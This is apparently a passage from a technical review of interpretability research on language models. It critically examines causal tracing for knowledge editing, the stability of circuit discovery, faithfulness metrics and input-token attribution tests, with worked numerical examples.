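Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) describe a case in *KnowledgeDebugger* that suggests an edited fact takes a different route through the model from the original fact. They converted GPT-2 XL's intermediate states into token scores while the model completed "Elon Musk was born in". In the original model, "South", the start of "South Africa", became the top token at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17, the new answer, "Germany", was already the top token at layer 24. If the edit had simply replaced the stored birthplace,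 the new answer should have appeared at a similar depth to the old one.

None of this establishes that tracing locates stored facts. Benz and colleagues also found that rewording a prompt about the Eiffel Tower moved the layer that tracing picked out from 16 to 12 or 20, although the model's weights had not changed. This is easier to explain if tracing follows the route that information takes for a particular wording. But they tried only a few examples, and if several layers have similar effects, a small change can shift the largest effect to a distant layer.

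Tracing has been more useful for choosing the token than for choosing the layer. Hase and colleagues note that ROME works better on average when it targets the last subject token, as the traces suggested. They add that a comparison for individual facts would be stronger evidence.

### Choosing layers in newer models

Researchers still use tracing to choose where to edit. *Moir* (2026), for example, reports traces of six model configurations and selects six neighbouring layers in each according to their combined indirect effect.

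Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, tested how much the choice of layer affects editing accuracy. Using a more stable version of ROME, they edited facts at every layer of GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B. They compared the best layer for each fact with the single layer that worked best across a dataset, and also reported results for layers chosen by tracing. The figures below are rewrite accuracies, where 1 is perfect.

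| Model and dataset | Best layer for each fact | Best single layer | Layer chosen by tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, CounterFact | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.942 |
| GPT-2 XL, WikiBio | 0.890 | 0.826 | 0.689 |
| Gemma3-12B, WikiBio | 0.930 | 0.854 | 0.682 |

The researchers chose the layers in the first two columns using the test results, so those scores benefit from hindsight. Even so, tracing did clearly worse on WikiBio, though Datta and colleagues report that it beats choosing a layer at random. Their own method, which compares how the old and new answers would each change a layer's weights, improved the overall score in GPT-2 XL by an average of 1.94 per cent over tracing. So the average trace can be a reasonable guide to which layer to edit, even if it isn't the best one.

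How well tracing predicts editing success also depends on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* compared average tracing effects with average editing success across groups of four layers. The rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits still worked well at layers with low tracing effects. Two other ways of locating recall agreed closely with tracing in both models, so the low correlation in Dream is probably not due to a fault specific to tracing. The high correlation in LLaDA is compatible with the near-zero correlations in GPT-J because it compares layers after averaging over facts, while the GPT-J correlations compare facts at a fixed layer.

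*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared editing the layers chosen by tracing in Gemma3, a model that also handles images, with editing its last three layers. Tracing did better on four of five measures, but three of those four differences were under half a point. The last three layers are also a weak baseline, since other work favours editing earlier ones.

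### Judging an attribution by whether an edit works

Testing an attribution through editing assumes that the attribution found the right place and that edits work best there. A failed edit shows only that at least one of these assumptions is false. A successful edit is informative only if the same edit would have failed elsewhere.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, describe a case where a successful edit was misleading. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, using an earlier method to select the 16 of its 1,024 attention heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. A simple edit to these heads improved the model's answers far more than the same edit to randomly chosen heads. But when Wang and Veitch trained the best edit they could find for each set, the random heads often did just as well, and both sets came close to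 the result of fine-tuning across the model. Five of 24 single heads picked at random were also about as effective. The advantage of the selected heads had come mostly from the type of edit, so it was poor evidence that the model stores truthfulness in them.

Researchers can test whether editing in the right place helps only if they know where a model stores a fact. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) controlled the location by training models on facts about fictitious authors while updating only a random 10 per cent of the vectors in the MLP output matrices. They then tried to make the models forget those facts by changing either the same vectors or an equally large random set elsewhere. Across two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, four unlearning methods and two measures of the balance between forgetting and retaining other knowledge, they found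 no significant difference (all p-values were above 0.3). Five random seeds per comparison could miss a small advantage, but the differences were small and went in both directions. Even a method that located the facts perfectly would have failed this editing test, so failing it cannot show that a method located them wrongly.

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable view of localisation because they also tested whether forgotten information could return. They planted personal details of invented people in chosen weights of models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. In the smaller model, a standard unlearning method called SimNPO suppressed email addresses almost as well as a method given the correct weights. Yet the size and direction of SimNPO's changes barely distinguished the correct weights from the rest, scoring 0.515 on a scale where 0.5 is chance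 and 1 is perfect. The method given the correct weights scored 0.915, as expected from its design.

They then fine-tuned the models to answer questions about other people and checked whether the forgotten details resurfaced. The informed method leaked the fewest email addresses, although SimNPO was equally resistant for numerical details. This suggests that changing the right weights may matter for erasing information durably, even if it matters little for changing the immediate answer. However, the informed method also used a different unlearning algorithm, which could explain the difference. Lee and colleagues used the same algorithm throughout and changed only the location.

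Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, also argue that an edit's robustness depends on its location. They compared components found by causal tracing with MLP layers where earlier research suggested the model looks up the fact. They propose editing the lookup layers because, if the fact still enters the running sum, someone may find another way to extract it. That is a reason to prefer one location over another even when edits at both change the answer, and a rewrite score cannot detect the difference.

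## Finding the same circuit again from resampled data

Another way to test an attribution is to repeat the analysis on different inputs and see whether it finds the same components. Méloux and colleagues, who treat average effects as statistical estimates, did this for whole circuits and found that the circuit often changed considerably when they resampled the inputs. They attribute this mainly to variation in scores between inputs, which is real but cannot explain the result by itself.

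A circuit is a set of connections, called edges, between a model's components. To find one, a researcher first scores every edge on each pair of clean and corrupted prompts by how much corrupting the edge changes the output. The researcher then combines each edge's scores over all the pairs, usually as a mean or a sum, and selects high-scoring edges. Méloux and colleagues start with the 30 edges that have the largest absolute scores and add more, up to 2,000, until the selection contains a path from input to output. According to *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026), this greedy method also removes edges that lead nowhere or have nothing leading into them. The final circuit can therefore have far fewer than 30 edges.

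### Attribution patching

Exact scoring needs a separate patched run for every component or edge and every prompt pair. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, give the example of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, which has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once, using one run on each prompt and one backward pass. The backward pass calculates gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each activation changes:

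estimated effect = (corrupted activation − clean activation) · gradient at the clean activation

Activations are vectors, so the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. Edge attribution patching (EAP) is the version for edges.

This is a first-order approximation, because it assumes that the gradient is constant between the clean and corrupted activations. That is often false for attention. Suppose a head attends to two tokens, and its weight on the first is a sigmoid function of a score (the figures are invented). On the clean prompt the score is 6 and the weight is 0.998. On the corrupted prompt the score is −2 and the weight is 0.119, so the true change in weight is −0.88. But the curve is almost flat at 6, with a gradient of about 0.0025, so multiplying the gradient by the score change of −8 gives an estimate of −0.02, which misses nearly the whole effect.

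Kramár and colleagues found many such misses in Pythia-12B, a model with 12 billion parameters. They address them by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for what comes after them.

Kramár and colleagues also describe how attribution patching can miss a component whose effects cancel. A component may raise the answer's score directly while causing later layers to lower it. If the direct effect is 5.0 and the effect through later layers is −4.8, the true total is 0.2. Overestimating the size of the second effect by 4 per cent reduces the estimated total to 0.008, and the component looks irrelevant. To break up such cancellations, they set the gradient through one layer at a time to zero and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. They also recommend using attribution patching only to shortlist components, then checking the shortlist with exact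 patching.

EAP-IG (IG stands for integrated gradients), the variant that Méloux and colleagues study most closely, replaces the single gradient with the average of gradients taken at several points between the two inputs. In the attention example, the gradients at scores of 5, 3, 1 and −1 average 0.111, and multiplying by −8 gives −0.89, close to the true −0.88.

The example is favourable to the method because the score moves in equal steps. In the usual version of EAP-IG, the input embeddings move in equal steps, and an activation deeper in the network may do most of its moving in one of them. Wu and colleagues therefore weight each gradient by how far the activation moves in that step, a quantity known as conductance:

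EAP-IG score = total change in activation × mean gradient

conductance = sum over steps of (gradient at that step × change in activation during that step)

Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 0.9 in the first of two steps, where the gradient is 1, and from 0.9 to 1.0 in the second, where the gradient is 10. EAP-IG multiplies the total change by the average gradient, which gives 1.0 × 5.5 = 5.5. Conductance multiplies each step's change by that step's gradient and adds the results, which gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9. This is the true change in the output if each gradient holds throughout its step. Wu and colleagues prove that when the output is a sum of separate branches, conductance always ranks the branches in the same order as exact patching, whereas integrated gradients can get the order wrong, but their proof does not cover branches that interact.

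### How much the circuits changed

Méloux and colleagues searched for circuits in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B, and its instruction-tuned version. They used three tasks: name completion, the greater-than task with years, and subject–verb agreement, in which the model continues "The worker" or "The workers" with a verb.

For name completion in GPT-2 small, exact edge effects often had a coefficient of variation of about 0.5 across inputs. This is the standard deviation of an edge's scores divided by their mean. With the gradient-based approximation, it was often above 1.

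They then changed the inputs by drawing 100 bootstrap datasets from the original with replacement, generating new datasets, and paraphrasing the prompts. Each bootstrap dataset repeated some inputs and omitted others. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number of distinct edges in the two together. Circuit error is how often a circuit's answer differs from the model's.

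| Change to the inputs | Mean overlap | Mean circuit error | Overlap without the agreement task | Error without the agreement task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 0.440 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.300 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrases | 0.799 | 0.150 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The last two columns average the paper's results for individual models and tasks. They compare the rows on the same tasks, because the researchers did not paraphrase the agreement prompts. In the original averages, the error with paraphrasing seems to be half the error with new datasets, but on the same tasks the two errors are almost equal.

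Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.561 have about 72 per cent of their edges in common. But 0.561 is an average, and overlap varied widely. Under the bootstrap, it was 0.33 for the instruction-trained Llama on the greater-than task and 1.00 for GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement. The GPT-2 small circuit was a single edge, so its overlap is little evidence of how stable larger circuits are.

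Circuits were generally less stable in the Llama models than in GPT-2 small, and instruction training made little difference. Méloux and colleagues take this as a sign that reliable circuits are harder to find in more capable models. But they compared GPT-2 small with just two closely related Llama models, so size is only one of several possible reasons for the difference.

The search settings also mattered. In the instruction-trained Llama, the researchers compared the circuits from seven configurations with the median circuit, the one most typical of the seven. On the greater-than task, one configuration's circuit shared 3 edges out of 35 with the median circuit, an overlap of 0.086. The difference in size explains part of this low overlap, since a circuit of 10 edges cannot overlap one of 28 by more than 0.36. On name completion, another configuration's circuit shared 1 edge out of 14,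 an overlap of 0.071.

A further experiment on GPT-2 small added noise to the token embeddings, with amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. The circuits changed as the noise grew, and their overlap varied most at an amplitude of about 0.2. Méloux and colleagues point out that each amplitude defines a different counterfactual. A component may matter for a small disturbance but not for a large one, so the circuits found at two amplitudes can differ without either being wrong.

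### Variable scores can have a reliable average

The circuit depends on averaged scores, and an average varies much less than the scores behind it. If the inputs are independent, the standard error of the mean is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of inputs:

standard error / mean = coefficient of variation / √n

With 100 inputs, the standard error is 5 per cent of the mean if the coefficient of variation is 0.5 (0.5 / 10), and 10 per cent if it is 1. Méloux and colleagues describe the approximate scores as having a signal-to-noise ratio below 1, but that is the ratio for one input. It would be about ten times higher for an average over 100 inputs.

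The coefficient of variation also exaggerates the problem for weak edges. An edge with a mean close to zero has a very large coefficient even when its scores vary little. Such an edge has almost no chance of entering the circuit, so its variation matters much less than that of edges near the cutoff.

Suppose only one of two edges can make the cutoff, and their true means are 1.00 and 0.95. The table shows how often the weaker edge would make it, assuming the two averages are independent and normally distributed.

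| Coefficient of variation | 100 inputs | 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23% | 1% |
| 1.0 | 36% | 13% |

If the stronger edge had a mean of 2.00 instead, the weaker one would almost never rank higher. So spread across inputs makes circuits unstable only when the edges are closely matched, the cutoff is hard and there are too few inputs. In practice, two edges often score high on the same inputs, which would make their order more stable than it is in the table.

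Because every edge in a circuit must lie on a complete path, losing one edge also removes any others that reach the output only through it. For GPT-2 small, the overlaps between bootstrap circuits sometimes formed separate clusters, and Méloux and colleagues conclude that the search alternates between incompatible circuits that fit equally well. But one borderline edge could produce the same clusters if a group of other edges depends on it, even if the edge scores hardly changed.

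Using more data reduces sampling noise but does not remove systematic error. If attribution patching underestimates an edge on every input because attention is saturated, the average over a million inputs will be stable but still too low.

Wu and colleagues tested whether a better scoring method makes circuits more consistent across samples. They drew four separate samples of 1,000 from about 10,000 prompts per task and looked for a circuit with each. They did this for four models, the largest being GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B. Circuits based on conductance overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG, and often more, while reproducing the models' behaviour about equally well. Both methods used the same inputs, so at least some of EAP-IG's instability comes from how it scores edges.

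### Why bootstrap samples agreed less than new datasets

Resampling one dataset changed the circuits more than generating new datasets did. This is odd because bootstrap samples share a parent dataset, so if anything their circuits should agree more. The fact that a bootstrap dataset contains only about 63 per cent of the original inputs does not explain the result, because its mean varies around the original mean about as much as the mean of a new sample of equal size varies around the true mean.

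Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges vary with sampling noise, while the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts. But a new dataset also contains sampling noise.

The circuit errors point to another explanation for name completion. In Llama-3.2-1B, the average error was 0.66 under the bootstrap and 0.15 with new datasets. Drawing the same prompts in different proportions should not quadruple the average error. The researchers list two sources of prompts for this task, an existing dataset and a program that generates new sentences. If they resampled the existing dataset and used the program to create the new ones, the prompts differed as well as the sampling method.

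This is unlikely to be the full explanation. On the greater-than task, the same model had similar errors under both conditions, 0.21 and 0.24, yet the overlap rose from 0.42 to 0.74. Larger generated datasets could produce such a gap, because their averages would have smaller standard errors. Repeating the comparison with prompts from the same source and equal numbers of inputs would show how much of the difference remains.

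### Different circuits for different templates

Some of the variation in circuits between inputs reflects real differences in how the model does the task. Wu and colleagues took 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts written from different templates and found a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each prompt. The circuits formed two groups, which corresponded to different templates. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but had almost nothing in common across groups.

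This can be consistent with the overlap of 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues report for paraphrases, because their figure covers other tasks and compares circuits averaged over whole datasets. If every dataset contains a similar mixture of templates, the average circuit will be much the same each time, even if it combines two mechanisms and describes neither. High overlap between datasets therefore does not show that one circuit handles every prompt.

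Wu and colleagues go further and argue that finding a comprehensive circuit for a task may be infeasible, because people can phrase a task in endless ways. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, since it comes from a limited set of templates for simple tasks, and many unseen templates might still fall into a few groups.

### The score depends on what surrounds the circuit

A circuit's faithfulness score depends on how the researcher ablates everything outside the circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) breaks such a test down into six choices:

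- the size of the parts, such as whole heads or single neurons;
- whether to ablate components, edges or longer paths;
- the replacement value, such as zero, a mean, noise or an activation from another input;
- whether to ablate at every token or only at some;
- whether to damage a clean run or repair a corrupted one;
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it.

No two of the earlier studies that the paper compares make all of these choices the same way, so a score of 0.9 in one study is not directly comparable with 0.9 in another.

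In Méloux and colleagues' results for name completion in the instruction-trained Llama, two configurations selected exactly the same six edges. One replaced the excluded activations with those from the corrupted run and had a circuit error of 0.69. The other replaced them with averages calculated separately for each position and had an error of 0.82. Since the model and the edges were the same, the difference must come from the replacement values.

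Very different circuits can also get the same score. In Llama-3.2-1B, a circuit of 7 edges and one of 117 both had an error of 0.64 on name completion and, to the precision reported, the same KL divergence from the model. With an error that high, probably neither set of edges affects the output much, and the prediction comes almost entirely from the corrupted activations around them, though the two circuits could also be equally good descriptions of the mechanism. Scoring an empty circuit, with every edge corrupted, would show how much of the agreement with the model is due to a circuit's edges.

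The results for GPT-2 small's one-edge circuit for subject–verb agreement are also hard to trust. Its average error under the bootstrap was 0.08, but its reported KL divergence was zero. Identical output distributions would give identical predictions, so at least one of the two measures is incomplete.

Wu and colleagues score faithfulness as a ratio. They measure how far the output moves between the corrupted and clean prompts, first with only the circuit responding and then with the whole model:

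faithfulness = change with only the circuit responding / change in the whole model

A value of one means the circuit reproduces the whole change. This ratio, like normalised effects in causal tracing, is unstable when the denominator is small. Wu and colleagues found that extremely poor scores on single prompts tended to occur where the model's own change was small, and they regard most of this variation as harmless.

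Méloux and colleagues say they evaluated each circuit on the data used to find it, which is common practice. They conclude from the high error under the bootstrap that the circuits generalise poorly, but testing that would require inputs not used in the search.

### Backup components

Backup heads can also cause a circuit to leave out the head they stand in for. Suppose an attention head normally adds 1.0 to the logit difference, and its backups compensate for 70 per cent of the loss when it is corrupted, as in the name-completion task. Corrupting the head then lowers the logit difference by only 0.3, so it ranks below a head that adds 0.4 and has no backup, although it normally contributes more than twice as much.

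If the backup heads respond strongly on some prompts and weakly on others, the head's score will also vary between prompts, and near a cutoff the head may be included in one circuit but not the next. If the backups respond only to a large disturbance, a gradient-based score computed on the clean prompt will not reflect them, and the estimated effect will be closer to 1.0 than to 0.3. The gradient estimate would then disagree with exact patching but better describe what the head normally does.

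Backup can also make a circuit seem more faithful than it is. When a circuit omits the main head but includes its backup, ablating everything outside the circuit disables the main head and may cause the backup to take over. The circuit then reproduces the answer by a route that the intact model hardly uses.

Researchers can look for backup heads by corrupting the suspected heads together and checking whether the damage exceeds the sum of the separate effects. They can also hold later layers at their clean values while corrupting the main head, so that those layers cannot compensate. Repeating the search on new data will not reveal a backup head that works the same way on every input, because the main head's score will be low each time.

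### Reporting the uncertainty

Méloux and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a circuit also report the average overlap between bootstrap circuits and the coefficient of variation of the circuits' error. They want researchers to justify their settings, try others, and disclose when a mechanism appears only under some settings. For noise-based corruption, they advise repeating the search over a range of noise amplitudes.

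They also suggest replacing the single circuit with a distribution over possible circuits, for which the bootstrap gives a first approximation. We can be more confident in an edge that appears in 95 of 100 circuits than in one that appears in 40. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) already use bootstrapping during the search to identify edges with consistent scores. Combined with two other changes to edge selection, this gave more faithful circuits than earlier methods on several tasks and models, but the combined result does not show how much the bootstrapping contributed.

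The variance analysis covers one family of methods and three tasks with clear right answers. It uses exact edge effects only for name completion in GPT-2 small, so the claim that effects vary widely in the Llama models is based on approximations that add variation of their own.

Méloux and colleagues also acknowledge that the Jaccard index weights every edge equally and could miss a stable core. Two 20-edge circuits that share their 14 strongest edges but differ in their 6 weakest have a Jaccard index of 14/26, or 0.54. That is slightly below the bootstrap average, even though the two circuits may describe nearly the same mechanism.

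## Scoring input tokens by removing or replacing them

Users often want to know which parts of the prompt led to the answer, and some attributions address this by scoring only the input tokens, not the network's components. The scoring methods frequently disagree, so researchers compare them by deleting each method's top-ranked tokens and measuring how much the answer degrades. As with Gaussian noise on embeddings, the answer may degrade because the altered input is unusual rather than because the deleted tokens mattered.

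### Four ways to score a token

Occlusion removes one token, for example by setting its embedding to zero, and records how much the output drops. Gradient times input estimates this drop without an extra run for each token. It takes the gradient of the output with respect to a token's embedding and multiplies it by the embedding. Like attribution patching, it assumes that the gradient stays constant. Integrated gradients, which EAP-IG adapts to circuits, instead averages the gradient over several steps between the real input and a baseline that represents no information.

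Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. For input tokens, the method starts from the baseline, adds the tokens one at a time, and measures how much each addition changes the output. A token's Shapley value is the average change from adding it, taken over all possible orders. The exact calculation needs the output for every subset of tokens, and 20 tokens have more than a million subsets. KernelSHAP therefore samples some subsets and fits a weighted linear model to the results, with one coefficient for each token.

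A function of two inputs shows how these methods can disagree:

f(x1, x2) = min(1, x1 + x2)

Let x1 be 1 if a film review contains "wonderful", let x2 be 1 if it contains "superb", and let each be 0 otherwise. Either word is enough for the full positive score of 1, and having both does not raise the score. The real input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0).

At (1, 1) the sum is 2, which is above the cap, so a small change to either input has no effect and both gradients are zero. Removing one word has no effect either, because f(0, 1) and f(1, 0) are still 1. Integrated gradients raises both inputs together from 0 to 1. The gradient for each word is 1 until the inputs reach 0.5 and 0 after that, so each word gets 0.5. For Shapley values, the word added first contributes 1 and the other contributes 0, so averaging over the two orders also gives each word 0.5.

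| Method | "wonderful" | "superb" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, exact | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, five steps | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The five-step version takes the gradient at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and only the first two points lie on the slope.

The two words form an OR, so corrupting one at a time gives both a score of zero. These scores correctly predict that removing either word alone changes nothing, but wrongly predict the same for removing both. Scores of one half each add up to the effect of removing both, but overstate the effect of removing only one.

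### Erasing the top-ranked tokens

DeYoung and colleagues (2020), who built the ERASER benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, introduced two measures that many later studies use. Let r be the tokens that an attribution ranks highest, and p the probability of the model's original answer:

comprehensiveness = p(answer | full input) − p(answer | input without r)

sufficiency = p(answer | full input) − p(answer | r alone)

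A good attribution has high comprehensiveness, because the answer fails without r, and a sufficiency close to zero, because r alone preserves the answer. In the film review, choosing only "wonderful" gives zero for both scores, which is ideal for sufficiency but the worst possible value for comprehensiveness. Choosing both words gives the ideal value for each score.

An erasure test repeats the comprehensiveness measurement while removing more and more tokens, starting with the highest-scoring ones. The attribution whose ordering lowers the answer's probability fastest counts as the most faithful.

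The answer's probability can also fall because the remaining text is broken. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) points out that this is a particular problem for autoregressive models, which are trained to predict the next token of complete text. Masked language models are trained to fill gaps, but for GPT-2, "a clear sense of purpose" with two words deleted may be unlike any text it was trained on. A fall in probability could then reflect the effect of damaged text on the model as much as how informative the missing words were.

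Hooker and colleagues (2019) raised this objection and suggested retraining the model on partly erased inputs, so that erased text would be familiar to it. Retraining takes a lot of compute, and it produces a different model from the one whose answer needed explaining. Hase and colleagues (2021) noted that on unfamiliar inputs, the importance of a word depends partly on the model's priors and less on what the model learned about such words, so the scores no longer measure what users think they measure.

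### Rewriting the tokens instead

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh replace erasure with rewriting. Their test uses a predictor, the model under study, and an editor, a second language model that rewrites parts of a text to fit a given label:

1. The attribution method ranks the tokens by how much they favoured the predicted label over the runner-up.
2. The experimenter masks the top 10 per cent of tokens.
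3. The editor receives the masked text and the runner-up label, and writes a complete text to match.
4. The predictor classifies the new text. If its label has not flipped, the experimenter masks another 10 per cent and tries again, stopping at 50 per cent.

An attribution scores well if the editor needs to change few tokens. The reasoning is that the editor needs fewer changes when the attribution method has found the tokens the predictor relies on.

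To train an editor, the researchers masked between 5 and 50 per cent of the tokens in a text, added its true label, and had the model reproduce the original. During the test they supplied a different label. They trained three editors, from GPT-J and from Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. The predictors were two versions of Gemma-2b, a small Google model. The researchers fine-tuned one separately for each dataset and used the other, the public instruction-tuned version, unchanged. They used 200 texts from each of three datasets. SST-2 and IMDB contain film reviews labelled positive or negative, and AG-News contains news articles labelled with one of four topics.

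### Checking that the new text is natural

To check whether rewriting avoids unfamiliar text, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh measured how improbable the predictor found 200 original texts and set a threshold at the 99th percentile. They counted any altered text above it as out-of-distribution. These are the percentages for the instruction-tuned Gemma on SST-2, averaged over all five levels of masking:

| Replacement | Tokens chosen by gradient norm | Tokens chosen by gradient times input | Tokens chosen by occlusion |
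|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B editor | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Pythia-2.8B editor | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| GPT-J editor | 8.3 | 5.2 | 10.9 |
| Deletion | 19.9 | 83.8 | 32.8 |
| Hiding the tokens from attention | 80.9 | 70.6 | 62.6 |
| Mask symbol | 94.8 | 99.5 | 93.3 |
| Unknown-word symbol | 97.5 | 100.0 | 97.3 |

(Gradient norm is the length of a token's gradient vector, without multiplying by the embedding.)

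In the deletion row, removing the tokens chosen by gradient times input produced out-of-distribution text about four times as often as removing those chosen by gradient norm. An erasure test that compares these two methods therefore also compares how badly their deletions damage the text, and subtracting the effect of random deletions would not fix this.

For the fine-tuned Gemma, almost none of the altered texts crossed the threshold, whatever the replacement. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh conclude that fine-tuning makes a model less sensitive to such alterations. But they also cite evidence that fine-tuning erodes the general knowledge of language a model needs to detect unusual text. The low percentages could mean that the fine-tuned model handles a string of mask symbols well, or only that its probabilities no longer reflect how unusual the string is.

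They then ranked the attribution methods separately under each type of replacement. All the rankings agreed well for the fine-tuned model, but only those from the three editors agreed well for the instruction-tuned model. This supports rewriting tokens over erasing them, although the editors may share biases because they had the same kind of training and two belong to the same family.

### The ranking of methods

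The table shows the average percentage of tokens masked across the three editors. A text that never flips counts as 50, which compresses the differences.

| Method | Fine-tuned, SST-2 | Fine-tuned, IMDB | Fine-tuned, AG-News | Instruction-tuned, SST-2 | Instruction-tuned, IMDB | Instruction-tuned, AG-News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 33.5 | 30.6 | 44.0 | 41.2 | 42.8 | 44.5 |
| Gradient times input | 41.0 | 36.3 | 43.3 | 43.2 | 41.6 | 43.4 |
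| Occlusion | 35.2 | 33.3 | 42.6 | 41.1 | 43.2 | 43.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 45.1 | 43.4 | 44.8 | 44.7 | 43.5 | 43.2 |
| KernelSHAP | 45.0 | 43.8 | 44.9 | 43.7 | 43.5 | 42.9 |
| Random order | 45.0 | 43.2 | 44.7 | 44.6 | 45.8 | 43.1 |

On the film reviews, gradient norm worked best for the fine-tuned model, with occlusion close behind. On SST-2, it let the editors flip 68 per cent of labels, against 22 per cent for a random order. The gaps were much smaller for the instruction-tuned model, and on AG-News no method consistently beat chance. The AG-News figures for that model are also inconsistent. With GPT-J as the editor, a random order flipped 17 per cent of labels. Even if every flip had needed only a tenth of the tokens, the average share would be about 43 per cent, but the paper reports 39.2 per cent.

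Integrated gradients and KernelSHAP, the two methods that handle the film-review example most sensibly, did no better than chance on the fine-tuned model. Part of the reason may be how Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh applied them. They used five steps and a baseline of zeros for integrated gradients. For both methods, but not for the others, they also scaled the scores for the predicted label and for the runner-up to the same length before subtracting one from the other. If two tokens score (3, 4) for the predicted label and (0.3, 0.4) for the runner-up, the difference is (2.7, 3.6) without scaling. With scaling, both sets of scores become (0.6, 0.8) and the difference is zero.

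The test may also suit some methods better than others. An editor needs words whose replacement would change the label, and these are not always the words that produced it. In "a very good film", the model may rely mainly on "good", but the editor can flip the label by replacing "very" with "hardly". Gradients measure how the output responds to change, so they may score better on this test without better explaining the original prediction. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge that an editor might also flip labels by exploiting shortcuts in the predictor. Their results cover only classification with two versions of one small model.

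### When the test resembles the method

Later work still relies heavily on deletion tests. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) uses them to evaluate an attribution method for answers that a model gives after several sentences of reasoning. The usual approach adds up each prompt sentence's direct influence on the answer, so it misses the influence a prompt sentence has by shaping an early step of the reasoning.

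CAGE scores the influence of every earlier sentence on each generated one. It sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest to add up to one. It then follows all the paths back to the prompt, multiplying the scores along each path and adding the results. In an invented example, an answer depends 0.1 on prompt sentence A, 0.3 on prompt sentence B and 0.6 on a reasoning step, and the step depends 0.8 on A and 0.2 on B. B has the higher direct score, but counting the path through the step gives A 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.58 and B 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.42.

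Walker and Ewetz tested this with five ways of computing the underlying scores. They replaced prompt sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, starting with the most important, and tracked the probability of the original output. CAGE beat the direct approach in all 40 comparisons, by 11 per cent on average. The comparisons covered two datasets, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 8 billion parameters, and two ways of summarising the fall in probability. Some wins were tiny, such as 0.184 against 0.185, and the 40 results are not independent because the two summaries measure the same kind of deletion.

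One of the five scoring methods replaces a sentence with end-of-sequence tokens and measures how much the log-probability of the generated text falls, which is almost the same operation as the test. This should help it against other scoring methods, but it does not explain why CAGE beats the direct approach, since both start from the same scores. CAGE also beat the direct approach with ReAGent, which fills the gaps with another model's predictions. These results are therefore good evidence that counting indirect influence improves predictions of which deletions will hurt the output. They are weaker evidence about what happens inside the model. Walker and Ewetz call the graph an abstraction rather than a direct account of the internal computation, and the graph omits every influence that lowered the probability of a sentence.

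They also ran a test without deletion, in which they inserted irrelevant sentences into maths problems and measured the fraction of original sentences whose attribution was between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, but its best average was only 0.635. This test has its own assumption, that the model should draw on every original sentence about equally.

Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, built a method for commercial models that reveal only their text. They train a surrogate to give low "energy" to prompts and responses that belong together. A second network, the interpreter, then learns to select the prompt sentences behind a given response sentence by minimising

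energy(selected sentences, target) − energy(remaining sentences, target) + a penalty for selecting many sentences

They evaluate the selection by the difference between two scores:

gap = retention of the target with only the selected sentences − retention with those sentences removed

They call the second score comprehensiveness, so a low value is good, whereas DeYoung and colleagues' measure should be high.

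The two formulas have the same structure, but the interpreter could still fail the test because it learns from the surrogate, while the test uses the real model. Rezaee and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B write biographies from lists of facts and measured retention in three ways. Entailment uses a separate model to judge whether the new text implies the target sentence, similarity compares sentence embeddings, and log-likelihood uses the probability of the target's tokens.

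| Method | Gap, entailment | Gap, similarity | Gap, log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained interpreter | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| String matching | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| LIME (linear fit to altered prompts) | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| Llama's own ratings | 0.066 | −0.099 | −0.147 |
| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

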